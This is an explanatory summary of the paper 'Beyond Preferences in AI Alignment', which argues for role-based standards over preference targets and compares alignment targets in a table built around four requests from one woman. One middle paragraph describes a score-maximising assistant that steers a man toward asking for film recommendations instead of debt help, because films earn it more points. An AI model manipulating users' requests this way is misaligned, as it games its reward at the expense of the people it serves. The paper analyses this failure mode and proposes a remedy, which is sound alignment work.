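*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI should learn the standards that suit its role instead of targeting preferences, much as people accept different duties as parents and as employees. A bakery's ordering system does its job well if it sends the right doughnuts. An AI at a diabetes clinic might respond to the same order with a question, because its role is different even though the customer's values are the same.

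The paper argues that chatbot makers already do something like this without describing it that way. Raters who pick the more helpful of two answers are judging how well each one meets a standard, and they don't have to want either answer themselves. Their ratings are evidence of what counts as good assistance, so the system can learn that separately from what a particular user likes.

For a general-purpose assistant, the paper suggests modeling it on an ideal human assistant, who does not claim to be certain what someone wants. If a woman has to choose between two very different careers, such an assistant helps her understand both and leaves the decision to her. It gives her values priority over a passing request and lets those values change, but does not manipulate her. It also takes other people into account. If she wants to hurt someone out of anger, it may try to talk her out of it, and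 it may refuse to harm anyone directly.

This handles revenge more simply than Harsanyi's exclusion of malice does. The assistant can refuse to wreck Bob's workshop without first deciding whether Alice's hatred is part of her deepest self, just as a decent secretary would.

An assistant that tries to maximise its total score across many tasks can gain by influencing which tasks people give it. For example, if it scores 9 points whenever it recommends a film that a man enjoys and 4 whenever it helps him with his debts, it has a reason to steer him towards asking for films. The paper's suggested remedy is another partial ordering, in which the assistant ranks outcomes only when the sequence of tasks is the same. It would prefer a good plan for his debts to a bad one but have no preference between an evening spent on debts and an evening spent on films, so it would gain nothing by influencing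 what he asks for. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to build this in at scale.

A role can have bad standards. A company could define an excellent sales assistant as one that sells people things they will regret buying. The paper's answer is that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate and agree on its standards, which would give customers a say as well as the company. But agreement can be hard to reach. Suppose a town must decide whether assistants may help people get contraception. If everyone must agree, there may be no rule. If a majority is enough, a woman who wants the pill could be outvoted, although the decision mostly affects her life.

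The proposal still requires AI to learn what people want. A good assistant has to find out, for example, whether a particular woman enjoys doughnuts and what she thinks about them when she isn't hungry. Standards for the role govern how it should use that knowledge and when it should stop.

### Four requests

Suppose a healthy woman of thirty makes four requests. She wants a doughnut, her fifth this week, though on reflection she would rather eat one a week. She wants diet cola because she likes the taste and hopes to lose a little weight. She wants help wrecking the workshop of a man who insulted her this morning. And she wants the contraceptive pill because, after years of thought, she does not want children. The table shows what an assistant would do under each proposed target, with "no answer" where the proposal does not settle it.

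| Target | Fifth doughnut | Diet cola | Revenge | Contraception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her present preferences | Buy it | Buy it | Help her | Get her the pill |
| Her genes | Nearly indifferent, unless it affects her fertility | Nearly indifferent, unless it affects her fertility | Help only if it would probably mean more descendants | Oppose it, unless delay would mean more descendants in the end |
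| Bodily goals | Offer greens, according to Miller, though her hunger signals disagree | No answer: her organs may disagree | No answer, beyond keeping her from injury | No answer: no rule weighs her ovaries against her wishes |
| Innate rewards | Depends on how food weighs against later illness | No answer until researchers know whether taste alone is the reward | No answer | No objection, since sex is a reward |
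| Evolved psychology | No answer of its own; ask what she would want on reflection | Probably buy it, since little is at stake | Refuse, if the man counts as part of her society | No answer of its own; "more evolved" values might oppose it |
| Considered preferences | Remind her of her limit | Buy it, after telling her the evidence | Refuse if she would regret it; extrapolated volition gives no support, since the victim objects | Get her the pill; extrapolated volition may give no answer |
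| Standards for a good assistant | Mention her limit, then let her decide | Tell her the evidence, then buy it | Try to calm her, and refuse | Inform her and respect her choice, if the agreed standards allow it |
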